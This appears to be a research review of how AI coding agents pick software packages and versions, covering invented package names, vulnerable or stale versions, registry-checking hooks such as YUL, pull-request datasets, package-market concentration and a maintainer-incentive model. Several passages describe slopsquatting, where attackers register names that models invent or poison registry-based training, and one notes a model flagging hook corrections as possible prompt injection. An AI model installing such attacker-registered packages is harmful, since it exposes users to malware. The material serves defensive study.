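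Both studies tested DeepSeek V3.2. In Churilov's test, 4.8% of the packages it mentioned did not exist. Dasu and colleagues gave it 22 requests that named non-existent JavaScript or Rust packages, and it complied with all of them. The second result does not show how often this happens in everyday use, because every request deliberately named a non-existent package. But it does mean that asking a model to use a package is a poor way to check whether the package exists.

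*Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) found a similar gap in models that people run on their own computers. The rate of invented names was 0 to 10% for routine requests and 40 to 73% for prompts designed as bait.

Models in the test by Dasu and colleagues failed 21 percentage points more often when the request sounded like routine work than when it was a question. That could be a problem for coding agents, which mostly receive tasks.

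### Agents that look names up

A coding agent can search the web or the registry before it installs anything, so it doesn't have to rely on memory. Churilov did not test such agents, and the other evidence is weaker.

In *Slopsquatting*, Park tested three coding agents for the security company Trend Micro in 2025. Claude Code and Codex invented about half as many package names as models working without an agent. Cursor, which Park had connected to live search and documentation services, invented fewer still, but all three agents invented some. Park ran the agents by hand on only ten tasks, chosen because they had produced the most invented names in an earlier round, so the results don't show how often agents invent names in normal work.

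Rubino, in *I benchmarked 10 LLMs on slopsquatting*, reports a bigger improvement. Rubino gave ten models 30 package names that models were already known to invent. Without a lookup tool, the models accepted between 0% and 87% of the names. With the tool, no model accepted more than 3%. However, Rubino makes the lookup tool. The test also contained only invented names, so it can't measure how often the tool would reject a real package.

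A lookup also helps only if the agent performs it. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studied a related problem, in which a user asks an agent to download a recent code repository without naming its owner. When the agent searched the web first, it found the right repository 93.4% of the time. It skipped the search in about a third of the runs, and in those it was wrong 99.1% of the time. The repositories were too new for the models to know well, so an agent would probably make fewer mistakes with established packages.

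The check can instead run outside the model. *YUL* (2026) describes a system that intercepts the agent's changes to the manifest before they are saved and blocks any that add a nonexistent package. This works however confident the model is, and the agent doesn't have to decide to search.

But a package that exists can still be the wrong one. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, gives the example of someone who wants to extract tables from PDF files and is told to install tabula. That package is on PyPI, but it formats plain-text tables and has had no new release since 2012. The right package is tabula-py. A check that only confirms the name exists would approve tabula, and it would also approve malware once an attacker had registered an invented name. Raj and Sahu therefore add a second check, which uses the package's name and registry details to judge whether the package looks suspicious.

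Developers can also retrain a model to invent fewer names. Spracklen and colleagues tried this in their original study and reduced DeepSeek Coder's rate of invented names from 16.1% to 2.7%, but the share of programming problems it solved on the first attempt also fell, from 51.4% to 25.3%. *LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that mainly changes the parts of an answer that contain package names. It reduced invented names by 88% while maintaining the model's scores on standard coding tests.

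The newer method uses the registry to decide which names are real. If an attacker has already registered an invented name, the training would treat it as correct and make the model more likely to suggest it. Judging by Churilov's 1.1%, this would probably affect few names at present, but an attacker who knew how a company trained its models could register names for this purpose.

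## Repository records: what coding agents add to real projects

Pull requests show what coding agents propose for real projects, which already have dependencies and a maintainer who can reject the change. In the main public collection of these pull requests, agents often imported packages but seldom seemed to add new ones to the manifest. The versions agents chose had known security flaws somewhat more often than those people chose.

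### The AIDev dataset

*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) collects 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents (OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code) had opened on GitHub by 1 August 2025. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) explains that AIDev identifies agents by their bot accounts, by labels that their platforms add, or by details in the commits. AIDev therefore misses agents that leave no such trace, as well as code that never went through a pull request.

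Most of the research below uses a subset of AIDev that covers 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars and includes the changes to each file. The star threshold removes many abandoned experiments and most brand-new projects, where somebody has to choose every dependency for the first time.

Codex opened 21,799 (65%) of the pull requests in the subset, while Claude Code opened 459. All of these pull requests are more than a year old, and the agents have improved considerably since then.

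### Many imports, few new dependencies

Lukas Twist and Jie Zhang analysed 26,760 agent-authored pull requests for *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*. They counted only the import lines that agents added, so the figures exclude any use of a package that the file already imported.

| Language | Pull requests | Import any package | Import an external package | Add a dependency | New dependencies with a version |
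|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript and JavaScript | 7,480 | 40.0% | 38.1% | 0.1% | 100% |
| Python | 7,190 | 37.8% | 26.6% | 2.8% | 82.5% |
| Go | 10,107 | 12.6% | 3.2% | 0.2% | 100% |
| C# | 1,983 | 45.5% | 37.2% | 6.1% | 46.9% |
| All | 26,760 | 29.5% | 21.8% | 1.3% | 75.0% |

Go lowers the overall figures because it accounts for over a third of the pull requests and its programmers rely heavily on the standard library. Without Go, about 40% of the pull requests import a package and 2% add a dependency.

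An established project already has most of the packages it needs, and a bug fix rarely needs a new one. Twist and Zhang also suggest that agents may avoid new dependencies because they have trouble installing them.

Newer agents sometimes use no packages, even in a new project. In tests for *YUL*, Aman Sharma, Frank Reyes and Martin Monperrus gave Claude Code 60 tasks based on heavily downloaded packages, and ran each task three times with the model Opus 5.5. The agent declared no dependency in 34 of the 180 runs, including 21 of the 30 runs based on npm packages. Many of npm's most downloaded packages are small utilities, which are easy to replace with a few lines of code.

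Agents can also add unnecessary code by rewriting logic that already exists. Ma and colleagues describe an agent working on seaborn, a Python package for charts. It read a function it had written one task earlier, then wrote the same logic again instead of importing the function. Its solution was 262 lines long, compared with 68 for the reference solution, but it passed all ten tests, so a reviewer could not have detected the duplication from the test results.

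### How varied the choices are

Across the four languages, agents imported 3,988 different external packages. This variety is compatible with the results of the prompt experiments, even though models in those experiments kept returning to a few familiar names.

One reason for the variety is that agents tend to follow the packages a project already uses, and these differ between projects. Twist and Zhang think this context explains much of the variety.

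The other reason is that a count of distinct names doesn't measure how often each one appears. A thousand projects could all use React and still produce a count of 1,001 if each also used one package that no other project used. In the real data, React appears in 36% of the TypeScript and JavaScript pull requests that import an external package, and the testing package pytest appears in 42% of the equivalent Python ones.

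The count may also include some projects' own code. Twist and Zhang left out Rust because they couldn't tell a project's internal packages from external ones, and the Go data may have a milder version of this problem. Microsoft's rewrite of the TypeScript compiler, typescript-go, is among the ten most imported "external" packages in Go, probably mainly because agents were working on the compiler itself.

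New dependencies are better evidence of what agents prefer, since the project didn't already have them. In Python, familiar packages were again common. Of the 200 pull requests that added a dependency, 24 added Requests, 21 added NumPy and 18 added pandas. Two of OpenAI's own packages were about as common, added in 22 and 21 pull requests.

The 2,128 additions still included 1,119 different packages, but much of this variety came from a few pull requests that set up whole new projects and added many packages at once.

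### Two different counts

Singla, Amusuo and colleagues (2026) studied the same subset in *Understanding Security Risks of AI Agents' Dependency Updates* and counted 53,277 dependency changes by agents, compared with Twist and Zhang's 2,128.

Part of the difference comes from what each study counted. Twist and Zhang counted only new dependencies, in four languages. Singla and colleagues rebuilt each manifest as it was before and after the pull request, and counted every addition, removal and version change across seven package ecosystems. But they still found about 24,000 additions (45% of their total), 11 times as many as Twist and Zhang.

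Most of the remaining gap is probably in JavaScript and TypeScript. Twist and Zhang found only nine pull requests in those languages that added dependencies, and together they added 95 packages. In the other study, npm accounted for 71.8% of changes by agents and people combined.

This may be due to how the two teams read the files. In package.json, dependencies sit in a block under a heading, and the record of a change shows only a few lines around each edit. A program that processes added lines one by one may find a package name and version without the heading, and fail to recognise them as a dependency. C# project files label every dependency line as a package reference, and C# has the highest rate in Twist and Zhang's results.

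The 1.3% figure is probably too low, at least for JavaScript and TypeScript, although Twist and Zhang checked 100 changes per language by hand and neither paper compares its totals with the other's. The larger count could be too high, since it also depends on manifests rebuilt from partial records.

The agents also differ widely, which neither average shows. Codex made about 0.6 dependency changes per pull request, while the other four agents each averaged between 3.1 and 3.7. Because Codex opened 65% of the pull requests, any average that counts every pull request equally mostly describes Codex, even though it made only 23.6% of the agents' dependency changes.

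### Versions with known vulnerabilities

Choosing a dependency also means choosing a version. Version numbers usually have three parts, as in 4.17.21, where 4 is the major version. A change in only the last two parts should not break programs that use the package, but a new major version may require changes to those programs.

Singla and colleagues searched a database of published vulnerabilities for each version that agents and people had selected. They counted only vulnerabilities that were public before the pull request, so that whoever chose the version could have known about them.

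| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Versions selected | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Versions with a known vulnerability | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Share of those that need a major upgrade to repair | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Vulnerable versions removed or replaced | 826 | 1,975 |

The difference in the second row is about eight vulnerable selections per thousand. The repairs are a bigger concern, because maintainers may need to rewrite code when they move to a new major version. A patched version already existed for 86.6% of the agents' vulnerable selections, so an automatic check could have prevented most of them.

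Overall, agents introduced 98 more vulnerable dependency versions than they removed, while people removed 1,316 more than they introduced. This is weak evidence that agents are worse at the same work, because the two groups were probably doing different work. People made almost ten dependency changes per pull request, while agents made fewer than two. Someone clearing a backlog of security warnings will remove many vulnerable versions at once, and maintainers may not have given agents that task.

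For this reason, Singla and colleagues treat the human figures as context and did not test whether the 2.46% and 1.64% differ significantly. The selections also aren't independent, because a single new project based on an old template could add a dozen outdated packages. Differences in severity further complicate the comparison, since 12.0% of the vulnerabilities that agents introduced were critical, compared with 23.3% of those that people introduced.

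The higher share of major upgrades suggests that agents were choosing from older generations of packages, as a model would if it relied on versions from its training data.

### Versions recalled from memory

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, tested which package versions models specify when they have no tools. They asked ten models 1,000 Python questions posted on Stack Overflow between 2020 and 2025. The models had to give the version of each package, in a comment beside each import in one test and in a requirements.txt file, a common Python manifest, in the other.

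The format made a large difference. GPT-5.4 gave a version for 95% of packages in comments but only 6% in the manifest, despite the instruction. Twist and Zhang's figure of 75% for agents therefore doesn't reflect a fixed habit of the underlying models. Agents can see how an existing manifest is written, and some install commands add the version automatically.

In comments, the median version was released 9 to 31 months before the training cutoff, depending on the model. Wang and colleagues think this is because an older release has had more time to appear in tutorials and manifests. The models also tended to give the same versions. When they gave a version of Requests, it was 2.31.0 in 75% of cases, although the package has more than 50 releases.

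Some of the invented version numbers were close to real ones. For example, several models gave opencv-python 4.8.0, but the real releases have a fourth number, such as 4.8.0.74.

Between 36.7% and 55.7% of the answers with versions in comments involved at least one known vulnerability. The rate in real pull requests was far lower, at 2.46%, but the two figures measure different things. Wang and colleagues used only packages with at least one recorded vulnerability, and counted an answer as vulnerable if any of its packages was. They also counted vulnerabilities published after the model was trained, though most were public before then.

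The researchers also attribute some versions to models that didn't choose them. When a model gave no version, they assumed the latest release as of February 2026. The most common vulnerable choice in their results, Django 6.0.1, is attributed to all ten models, but it is too recent for nearly all of them to have learned about it. Most of those cases probably come from the researchers' assumption.

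Old versions also cause a more immediate problem because many no longer install on a current version of Python. In a separate set of tasks, 7.3% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's programs passed their tests when the model chose the versions itself, compared with 45.9% when the prompt supplied suitable ones.

Telling models to avoid vulnerable versions reduced the share of vulnerable answers by at most 2.2 percentage points, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's share rose from 50.5% to 54.8%. Supplying a safe version for each package brought the share down to between 10.9% and 27.6%. The models can evidently use safe versions they are given, even though they can't reliably recall them.

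Models can also misjudge whether a version meets a requirement such as "at least 2.0 but below 3". *SemVerBench* (Chen, 2026) tested this with 240 questions about the rules for npm, Python and Rust. The models handled the basic forms well, and including the relevant rule in the prompt corrected most of their errors on harder ones. Chen recommends that agents leave the question to a resolver. This is the part of an installer that works out which versions fit together, and it applies the rules exactly.

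### Checking the registry before the manifest changes

Agents can look up package versions, and their results depend heavily on whether they do. Sharma and colleagues measured this in October 2026 with two agents, Claude Code running Opus 5.5 and OpenCode running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They took the ten most downloaded packages from each of six ecosystems and, for each package, wrote a task that required its function but didn't mention dependencies.

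A dependency counts as stale if its declaration did not resolve to the latest release. The table shows the share of runs in which the package was stale, counting only runs in which the agent declared it.

| Ecosystem | Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions (automated builds and tests) | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
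| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| npm | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| PyPI | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| All | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |

GitHub Actions accounts for most of the stale runs. It has no install command, so both agents wrote version numbers from memory, such as version 4 of a common component that had reached version 7. Without GitHub Actions, the overall rates fall to 10% for Opus 5.5 and 22% for DeepSeek.

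The agents did well with npm and PyPI because they mostly used commands that fetch the latest version from the registry and write it into the manifest. Few of the npm runs used the package at all, so the zero for npm is less certain than the zero for PyPI. Still, for these two registries, an agent that uses the normal install command seems to avoid most of the problem that Wang and colleagues found.

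YUL, which also blocks invented package names, makes the lookup compulsory. It runs as a hook, a program that the agent's software calls automatically before an action. When the agent tries to save a manifest or run an install command that specifies a version, YUL looks up the latest release of each dependency in the registry. It blocks the action if a version is out of date or a range excludes the latest release.

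YUL then sends the agent a correction. If the agent tries to save NumPy 1.26.4, for example, the message gives 2.5.4 as the latest release. When the agent tries again, YUL runs the same check. A plain "npm install react" passes because it fetches the latest release.

With YUL installed, the final manifest listed the latest release in 39 of 42 stale runs with Opus 5.5 and 52 of 54 with DeepSeek. These figures don't measure whether the finished program worked with that release.

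Both DeepSeek failures occurred because the model treated the correction as suspect. The suggested versions were newer than its training data, and in 11 runs it flagged the message as a possible prompt injection, which is text planted to trick a model into following an attacker's instructions. It usually accepted the correction eventually, sometimes after checking it. Opus 5.5 never flagged the messages as suspect, probably because Claude Code labels them as coming from a hook and tells the model to trust them as it would the user. OpenCode presents the same text as an error of unknown origin.

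YUL also missed two declarations in a part of a Rust manifest that it doesn't read. Manifests that are ordinary programs, such as Python's setup.py, are even harder to analyze because they can build the list of dependencies in many different ways. Even when a manifest allows the latest release, the installer may install an older one because of a lockfile or an old version of the language.

An older version can also be the right choice. Both agents deliberately used old releases of the Kotlin programming language for a project that had to run on Java 7. A rule requiring the latest release therefore needs exceptions for such cases.

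The latest release is not always the safest either. If an attacker takes over a maintainer's account and publishes a malicious version as the latest release, YUL would direct agents to it until the registry removed it. A cooldown, which blocks installation of a new release until it has been public for a set time, reduces this risk but delays security fixes. It also conflicts with YUL's current rule, which would reject the older version that the cooldown requires. A tool could instead accept the newest release that has passed the cooldown, with an exception for urgent security fixes.

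## Market data: package popularity and variety

Models tend to suggest established packages, as Latendresse and colleagues found with Stack Overflow questions, but these suggestions may not increase the packages' use. A programmer may ignore a suggestion, or might have chosen the same package without it. Market data can help show whether use has changed, because they record which packages projects adopted before and after assistants arrived.

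According to the best available estimate, Python's dependencies became about 3% less varied after the wider release of GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, in 2021 (Batikas, 2026, *Generative AI and Market Structure in Open-Source Software*). Batikas presented the study as conference slides, which leave out some of the method. The number of new packages has grown quickly since 2025, although many may have few users.

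### How to measure variety

In a market for dependencies, a package's share is its number of dependents divided by the total for all packages. The Herfindahl index is the sum of the squared shares. If four packages have 25% each, the index is 4 × 0.25², or 0.25. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, it rises to 0.52, because squaring gives large shares more weight. Economists often multiply the index by 10,000, so a market with one package scores 10,000.

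Entropy falls as a market becomes more concentrated. It is the sum of each package's share multiplied by the natural logarithm of that share, with the sign reversed. The result is hard to interpret, so economists convert it into an effective number of packages by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of the entropy. This is the number of equally popular packages that would produce the same entropy.

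| Shares of four packages | Herfindahl index (× 10,000) | Entropy | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 2,500 | 1.386 | 4.0 |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 5,200 | 0.940 | 2.6 |

The second market still has four packages, but it is only about as varied as a market with two or three equally popular ones. The effective number of packages can therefore fall without any package disappearing.

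Batikas estimates that entropy fell by 0.030, which means the effective number of packages fell by about 3% (e^−0.030 ≈ 0.970), whatever the starting number. From a starting point of 961 effective packages, Batikas calculates a loss of 28. The arithmetic is right, but the slides don't show how Batikas calculated the 961.

### Comparing Python with R

The first version of Copilot was an autocomplete tool. In October 2021, GitHub opened it to users of JetBrains and Neovim, two widely used code editors. According to Batikas, the number of people with access rose from under 5,000 to about 100,000 within a month. Copilot fully supported Python but not R, a language used mainly for statistics and data analysis.

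Batikas treats this as a natural experiment. Many trends affect both languages, so subtracting the change in R from the change in Python should remove those trends and leave the effect of Copilot. The comparison covers 36 months and 1,351 packages that are on both PyPI and CRAN, R's main registry. Limiting it to these packages makes the Python and R groups more alike, since growing interest in a package's subject would probably affect both versions. The method also adjusts for differences that existed before October 2021, and Batikas got the same result with several other methods.

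The comparison would be unfair if GitHub had left out R because R packages were already following a different trend. Yeverechyahu, Mayya and Oestreicher-Singer (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models on Open-Source Innovation*, studied the same event and report that the model behind Copilot could write R. GitHub left the language out for commercial reasons related to licensing and customer support. This mostly removes the concern, though a company also has commercial reasons to favour a language that is growing.

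### Which packages gained

Batikas divides adoption into three levels of commitment. Starring or forking a package takes almost no effort, installing it takes more, and adding it to a manifest commits the project to it. An assistant makes unfamiliar packages easier to try, which should spread attention more widely. But Batikas argues that when developers have to commit, they fall back on familiar packages, which the assistant also favours.

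The table gives the changes in Python relative to R. A dash means that the change was not statistically significant.

| Packages, by dependents before Copilot | Forks | Downloads | New dependents per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| All packages | +2.6% | +10.3% | – |
| Quarter with the fewest | – | – | – |
| Second quarter | – | +8.7% | – |
| Third quarter | +2.8% | +29.0% | – |
| Quarter with the most | +5.4% | +8.8% | +0.219 |

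Only the packages that already had the most dependents gained new ones faster, by about one extra dependent every four and a half months. For the market as a whole, the Herfindahl index of dependencies rose by 1.90 on the 10,000-point scale, about as much as if a single package had grown from 1% to 1.7% of all dependencies. Stars, forks and contributors did not become more concentrated.

This broadly fits Batikas's argument, but the download figures fit it less well, because the largest rise, 29%, was among packages in the third quarter, not the most established ones. Automated builds also make downloads a poor measure of how many people tried a package.

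The last column also needs care because it counts dependents rather than giving percentages. Packages with many dependents usually already gain more each month, so an equal percentage increase for every package would be easiest to detect among the packages with the most dependents. The Herfindahl index and entropy are better evidence of concentration because they use shares.

### Evidence that Copilot was the cause

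To check the method, Batikas repeated the analysis as if Copilot's wider release had come in October 2020, a year early. If Python had already been concentrating faster than R, this placebo test should have shown an effect. It showed none in the Herfindahl index, entropy, the share of the top ten packages or the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality.

Batikas also compared Rust, which Copilot supported, with Haskell, which it did not. The Herfindahl index rose by 3.39 and entropy fell by 0.055, or about 5% fewer effective packages. These languages have different users from Python and R, so the result is less likely to be explained by a peculiarity of data science. But the comparison uses the same date, so it can't rule out some other change in late 2021 that favoured the languages GitHub had chosen to support.

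In another test, Batikas gave models similar to Copilot the beginnings of real import statements to complete. The models suggested packages in the top quartile by number of dependents 2.33 times as often. They had the same preference in R, but established packages gained extra dependents only in Python, where programmers had Copilot. The models' suggestions also predicted which packages gained dependents, while the packages' frequency in the training data did not.

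This is useful evidence for the mechanism, but the 2.33 figure is hard to interpret because real import statements mostly load popular packages. A model that completed every line correctly would also suggest popular packages more often. A stronger test would compare the model's suggestions with what programmers went on to type.

### Reasons for caution

The estimated effect of 0.030 is small compared with other movements in the data. Batikas plots the gap in entropy between Python and R on an axis from 0.4 to 1.0, so the gap seems to have moved by much more than 0.030 over the years. The result therefore depends heavily on how well the method accounts for existing trends. The slides give no margin of error for the estimate.

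Batikas also measures the effect of Copilot's availability rather than its use. If the effect is real, it should be larger among users, since the average includes many programmers who never tried the tool. But only about 100,000 people had access in the first month, so a 10% rise in downloads across the whole sample seems surprisingly large. However, access widened later, and a few users who run automated builds can generate many downloads.

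Copilot could also have helped established packages by improving their maintenance. Yeverechyahu and colleagues compared 1,187 popular Python packages with an equal number of similar R packages and found that Copilot increased commits by 28 to 40%. Most of the increase was in incremental work such as bug fixes, not new features. If this work made popular packages more reliable, programmers might have adopted them more even if Copilot had never suggested them.

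The control group also became less useful over time, because R programmers could get help from an assistant too once ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Yeverechyahu and colleagues ended their study then for that reason, but the charts in Batikas's slides run to 2024. Batikas acknowledges that any use of AI by R programmers pushes the estimate towards zero, which would tend to hide an effect.

### From autocomplete to agents

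Batikas calls the result a lower bound because a person using autocomplete still decides what goes into the manifest, whereas an agent can write the manifest itself. Batikas's inference that agents will have a larger effect is reasonable, but none of the study's data come from agents.

Later evidence doesn't clearly support the idea that AI assistants concentrate use on popular packages. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* found that agents imported a broad range of packages. Newer agents also write more of their own code. When an agent writes a small cache itself, no package gains a dependent. If agents mainly stop installing popular small utilities, concentration could even fall.

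Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, found signs that assistants encourage developers to explore. They trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions, applied it to GitHub commits up to the end of 2024, and compared the same developers during periods of heavier and lighter AI use. By the end of 2024, AI wrote about 30% of US developers' functions. That level of use was associated with a 2.2% increase in new packages and a 3.5% increase in new combinations of packages, though Corvinus University's summary of the research gives 2.7% for new combinations.

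Daniotti and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design their study primarily to identify cause and effect. A developer who starts an unfamiliar kind of project may need new packages and also ask an assistant for more help. In that case, the assistant would not have caused the developer to try new packages.

Even if assistants encourage developers to try more packages, developers' choices can become more alike and the market more concentrated. Suppose that ten developers each use a different package, and an assistant leads all of them to add NumPy. Each developer now uses two packages instead of one, but NumPy has half the market, and the effective number of packages has fallen from 10 to 6.3.

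The available evidence from the period since agents became common is mostly anecdotal. Staltz (2026) points out in *AI Has Taken Over Open Source* that Google searches for React date pickers, which let website users choose a date from a calendar, fell by roughly 80% between 2024 and 2026. Downloads of the package react-datepicker kept growing, and grew faster in 2026. The pattern resembles that of Tailwind CSS.

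Staltz, who works at the security company Socket, concludes that developers now leave such choices to AI. That is a plausible explanation for the searches, but the downloads don't show that react-datepicker is gaining share from its rivals. Malo and colleagues found that npm's total downloads also grew faster after February 2025, so a package could grow quickly without gaining any share. A better test would track each competing date picker's share of downloads.

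### More new packages

Assistants may also affect variety by making packages easier to create. Malo and colleagues measured the average yearly growth in new packages before ChatGPT's release, between that release and the first preview of Claude Code, and since that preview.

| Registry | Before December 2022 | December 2022 to January 2025 | Since February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI | 26% | 1% | 23% |
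| crates.io (Rust) | 39% | 19% | 123% |

Growth on crates.io is far higher than in any of the earlier periods. Growth on PyPI has only returned to about its old rate, so its recent acceleration looks dramatic partly because the previous two years were so slow.

That slow period puzzled Alexis Gallagher and Rens Dimmendaal of the company Answer.AI. In *So where are all the AI apps?* (March 2026), they asked why PyPI showed no surge in new packages if programmers had become so much more productive. The few spikes in their chart came from spam and malware. They added an update a month later because PyPI had gained more than 25,000 packages in March, almost twice as many as in March 2025. They did not yet know whether the higher rate would last.

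Growth on npm was even larger. Staltz found about 40,000 new packages a month until January 2026 and about 100,000 by May. Staltz also did a count limited to packages with at least 100 downloads a week, to exclude abandoned and fake ones. That count rose from about 3,000 a month in mid-2025 to more than 10,000 in 2026.

Automated downloads can get an unused package past this filter, and Staltz acknowledges that some publishers may be inflating their numbers. The filter may also exaggerate the growth, because Staltz seems to have applied current download counts to packages of every age, which would leave out older packages that have since lost their users.

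### Why the timing doesn't prove the cause

The acceleration came at about the same time as coding agents, but the dates don't match exactly. Malo and colleagues tested each month from August 2024 to August 2025 as the turning point, and growth increased after every one. The best fit was August 2024 for PyPI, half a year before the preview of Claude Code, and August 2025 for crates.io. Both dates are at the edge of the range, so the true turning points could lie outside it.

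Spam doesn't easily explain all of the growth. Malo and colleagues repeated the analysis using only PyPI packages with a second release within 90 days and only Rust packages with more than one version. Growth still accelerated on both registries. These filters remove many throwaway uploads, though an agent can publish a second version as easily as the first.

Malo and colleagues mention other possible explanations, such as changes in registry rules and in the population of developers. A natural experiment like the one with Copilot would be more convincing, but it would need a group of programmers without access to agents, and such groups are now hard to find.

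### How many packages AI wrote

Staltz tried to estimate AI's part in npm's growth by tracking em dashes, which coding assistants often use. Between January and May 2026, the proportion of new packages with an em dash in their README, the text that describes the package, rose from about 5% to 30%. Staltz treats the 5% as the normal human rate and concludes that AI is "more than doubling the number of packages per month".

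The figures don't quite support that. Packages with em dashes rose from 2,000 in January (5% of 40,000) to 30,000 in May (30% of 100,000). They account for 28,000 of the 60,000 extra packages a month, or a little under half.

Assistants may also have written some of the READMEs without em dashes, so any estimate of AI's share depends on how often assistants use them. If every AI-written README had an em dash and 5% of the others did, AI would have written about 26% of the READMEs in May. If only half of the AI-written ones had one, the share would be about 56%. Staltz didn't measure how often assistants use em dashes, and the rate probably varies between models and versions.

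A README is also weak evidence of who wrote the code, because a developer may write a package by hand and ask an assistant to describe it, or do the reverse. The dashes suggest that many more publishers were using AI in early 2026, but they can't be used to reliably count AI-written packages or to judge quality.

### Whether anyone uses the new packages

A new package adds variety to the market only if somebody adopts it. The closest evidence comes from apps, which are finished programs that people install. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked new apps in Apple's and Google's app stores, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps has risen broadly since mid-2025, though very little on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a larger share of new apps attracted almost no users.

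The new apps may be worse, or people may need more time to find them. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right. New packages could do better than new apps, because a coding agent can search a registry much faster than a person can browse an app store. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat growth in new packages as growth in useful choice.

Researchers disagree about whether generative AI has benefited existing projects. *The impact of generative AI on open-source projects* (Li, 2026), a master's thesis based on GitHub data, concludes that it led to more new projects but no more output within existing ones, where work became more concentrated. Yeverechyahu and colleagues, however, found a large increase in commits.

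Gallagher and Dimmendaal examined how often new versions came out for the 15,000 most downloaded packages on PyPI in December 2025. Among those created in 2014, the median package had six releases in its first year. For packages created after ChatGPT came out, the median was 13. AI can't explain most of this increase, because the median was already ten for packages created in 2019.

The exception was packages about AI, such as tools for building on language models. In the more downloaded half of the sample, AI packages created since ChatGPT's release had a median of 21 to 26 releases in their first year, compared with about ten for other packages. Their developers may be better at using coding assistants, or companies may be paying more people to work on these packages. Gallagher and Dimmendaal can't separate the two explanations.

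Their data also show that the kinds of packages that succeed have changed. AI packages make up 13% of the sampled packages from 2021 (185 of 1,396) and 37% of those from 2024 (423 of 1,150). This shift is much larger than the 3% loss of variety that Batikas attributes to Copilot, and it could have happened without assistants recommending anything, because many developers were building products that use AI and needed packages for that work.

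## An economic model of maintainers' incentives

Whether developers keep publishing and maintaining packages depends partly on what they get in return, so the surge in new packages doesn't show that they will. In January 2026, Koren and colleagues published an economic model of these incentives. If 70% of use goes through assistants and maintainers gain nothing from it, their formulas imply that the number of shared packages falls to 30% of its former level and that users end up about a third worse off, even though assistants make software easier to build.

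This result depends mostly on the assumption that maintainers' rewards fall in proportion to any drop in direct engagement. That assumption is realistic for a business that finds customers through its documentation, but much less realistic for a maintainer whose employer pays for the work.

### How the model works

A developer first decides whether to build a project. Building costs Φ, and the number of developers who go ahead, which economists call entry, is m. Nobody knows beforehand how good a project will be. Its quality, q, comes from a Pareto distribution, which produces many ordinary projects and a few outstanding ones. The chance that q exceeds some number x is x^(−γ), so with γ = 3, one project in eight has a quality above 2 and one in a thousand above 10.

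Once the developer knows the project's quality, they decide whether to share it as open source. Sharing costs τ, which covers packaging, documentation and upkeep. The reward is π per user, which combines money, reputation and career benefits. The developer shares the project if π times its number of users is at least τ, so lower-quality projects stay private.

Users then choose among the shared packages. Their tastes differ, but on average a package of quality q attracts users in proportion to q^σ. With σ = 1.5, a package that is twice as good as another gets about 2.8 times as many users.

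Finally, each user decides whether to use the package directly or through an assistant. The share of use that goes through an assistant, v, depends on how productive the assistant is and on θ, which measures how readily people switch between the two. With θ = 3, an assistant that is 33% more productive than direct use would account for 70% of use. Having the choice multiplies the average user's productivity by u = (1 − v)^(−1/θ), which is 1.49 here.

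| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| m | Developers who build a project (entry) | result |
| m_s | Shared packages | result |
| Φ | Cost of building a project | result |
| τ | Cost of sharing and maintaining it | unchanged |
| π | Reward per user | 30% of its old level |
| γ | How rare outstanding projects are | 3 |
| σ | How strongly users favour better packages | 1.5 |
| β | How much new software depends on existing packages | 1/3 |
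| θ | How readily users switch between direct and mediated use | 3 |
| v | Share of use that is mediated | 0.7 |
| u | Productivity gain from having an assistant | 1.49 |

Developers keep entering until their expected reward, minus the cost of sharing, just covers the cost of building. Changes in π or Φ therefore change how many enter.

### Cheaper building, smaller rewards

Assistants lower the cost of building new packages by making it easier to use the existing packages that go into them. With β = 1/3, multiplying productivity by 1.49 cuts this cost by about an eighth.

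AI coding assistants also reduce π, the developer's reward per user. Koren and colleagues assume that π is proportional to 1 − v, the share of direct use, so when 70% of use is mediated, a developer gets 30% of the reward per user that fully direct use would bring.

With the values in the table, the model's equation for entry simplifies to

m ∝ u^(3/8) × π^(5/4)

The general exponents are β/η for u and (1 + β/σ − β/γ)/η for π, where η = 1 − β/γ. Easier building multiplies entry by 1.49^(3/8), or 1.16, and the smaller reward multiplies it by 0.3^(5/4), or 0.22. Together they leave entry at about 26% of its former level. The reward's exponent is above 1 because lower entry leaves fewer packages to build on, which makes new projects harder to build and reduces entry further.

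The weakest shared package earns exactly τ, and with γ = 3 and σ = 1.5, the average one earns 2τ. If the number of users is fixed at 1, the total reward is π, so the number of shared packages is π/(2τ). This number falls in proportion to π, to 30% of its original level, and a lower cost of building does not raise it.

In the model, users' welfare is the product of the average quality of packages, their own productivity (u) and a term for the variety available (m_s^(1/σ)). Quality falls by 5%, productivity rises by 49% and the variety term falls by 55%, so welfare falls to 0.95 × 1.49 × 0.45, or about 64% of its former level.

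The table compares this with an earlier stage, in which developers build with AI, users still deal with projects directly, and rewards hold steady.

| Compared with no AI | Only developers use AI | 70% mediated use, reward falls |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 116% | 26% |
| Shared packages | 100% | 30% |
| Average quality | 105% | 95% |
| Users' welfare | 105% | 64% |

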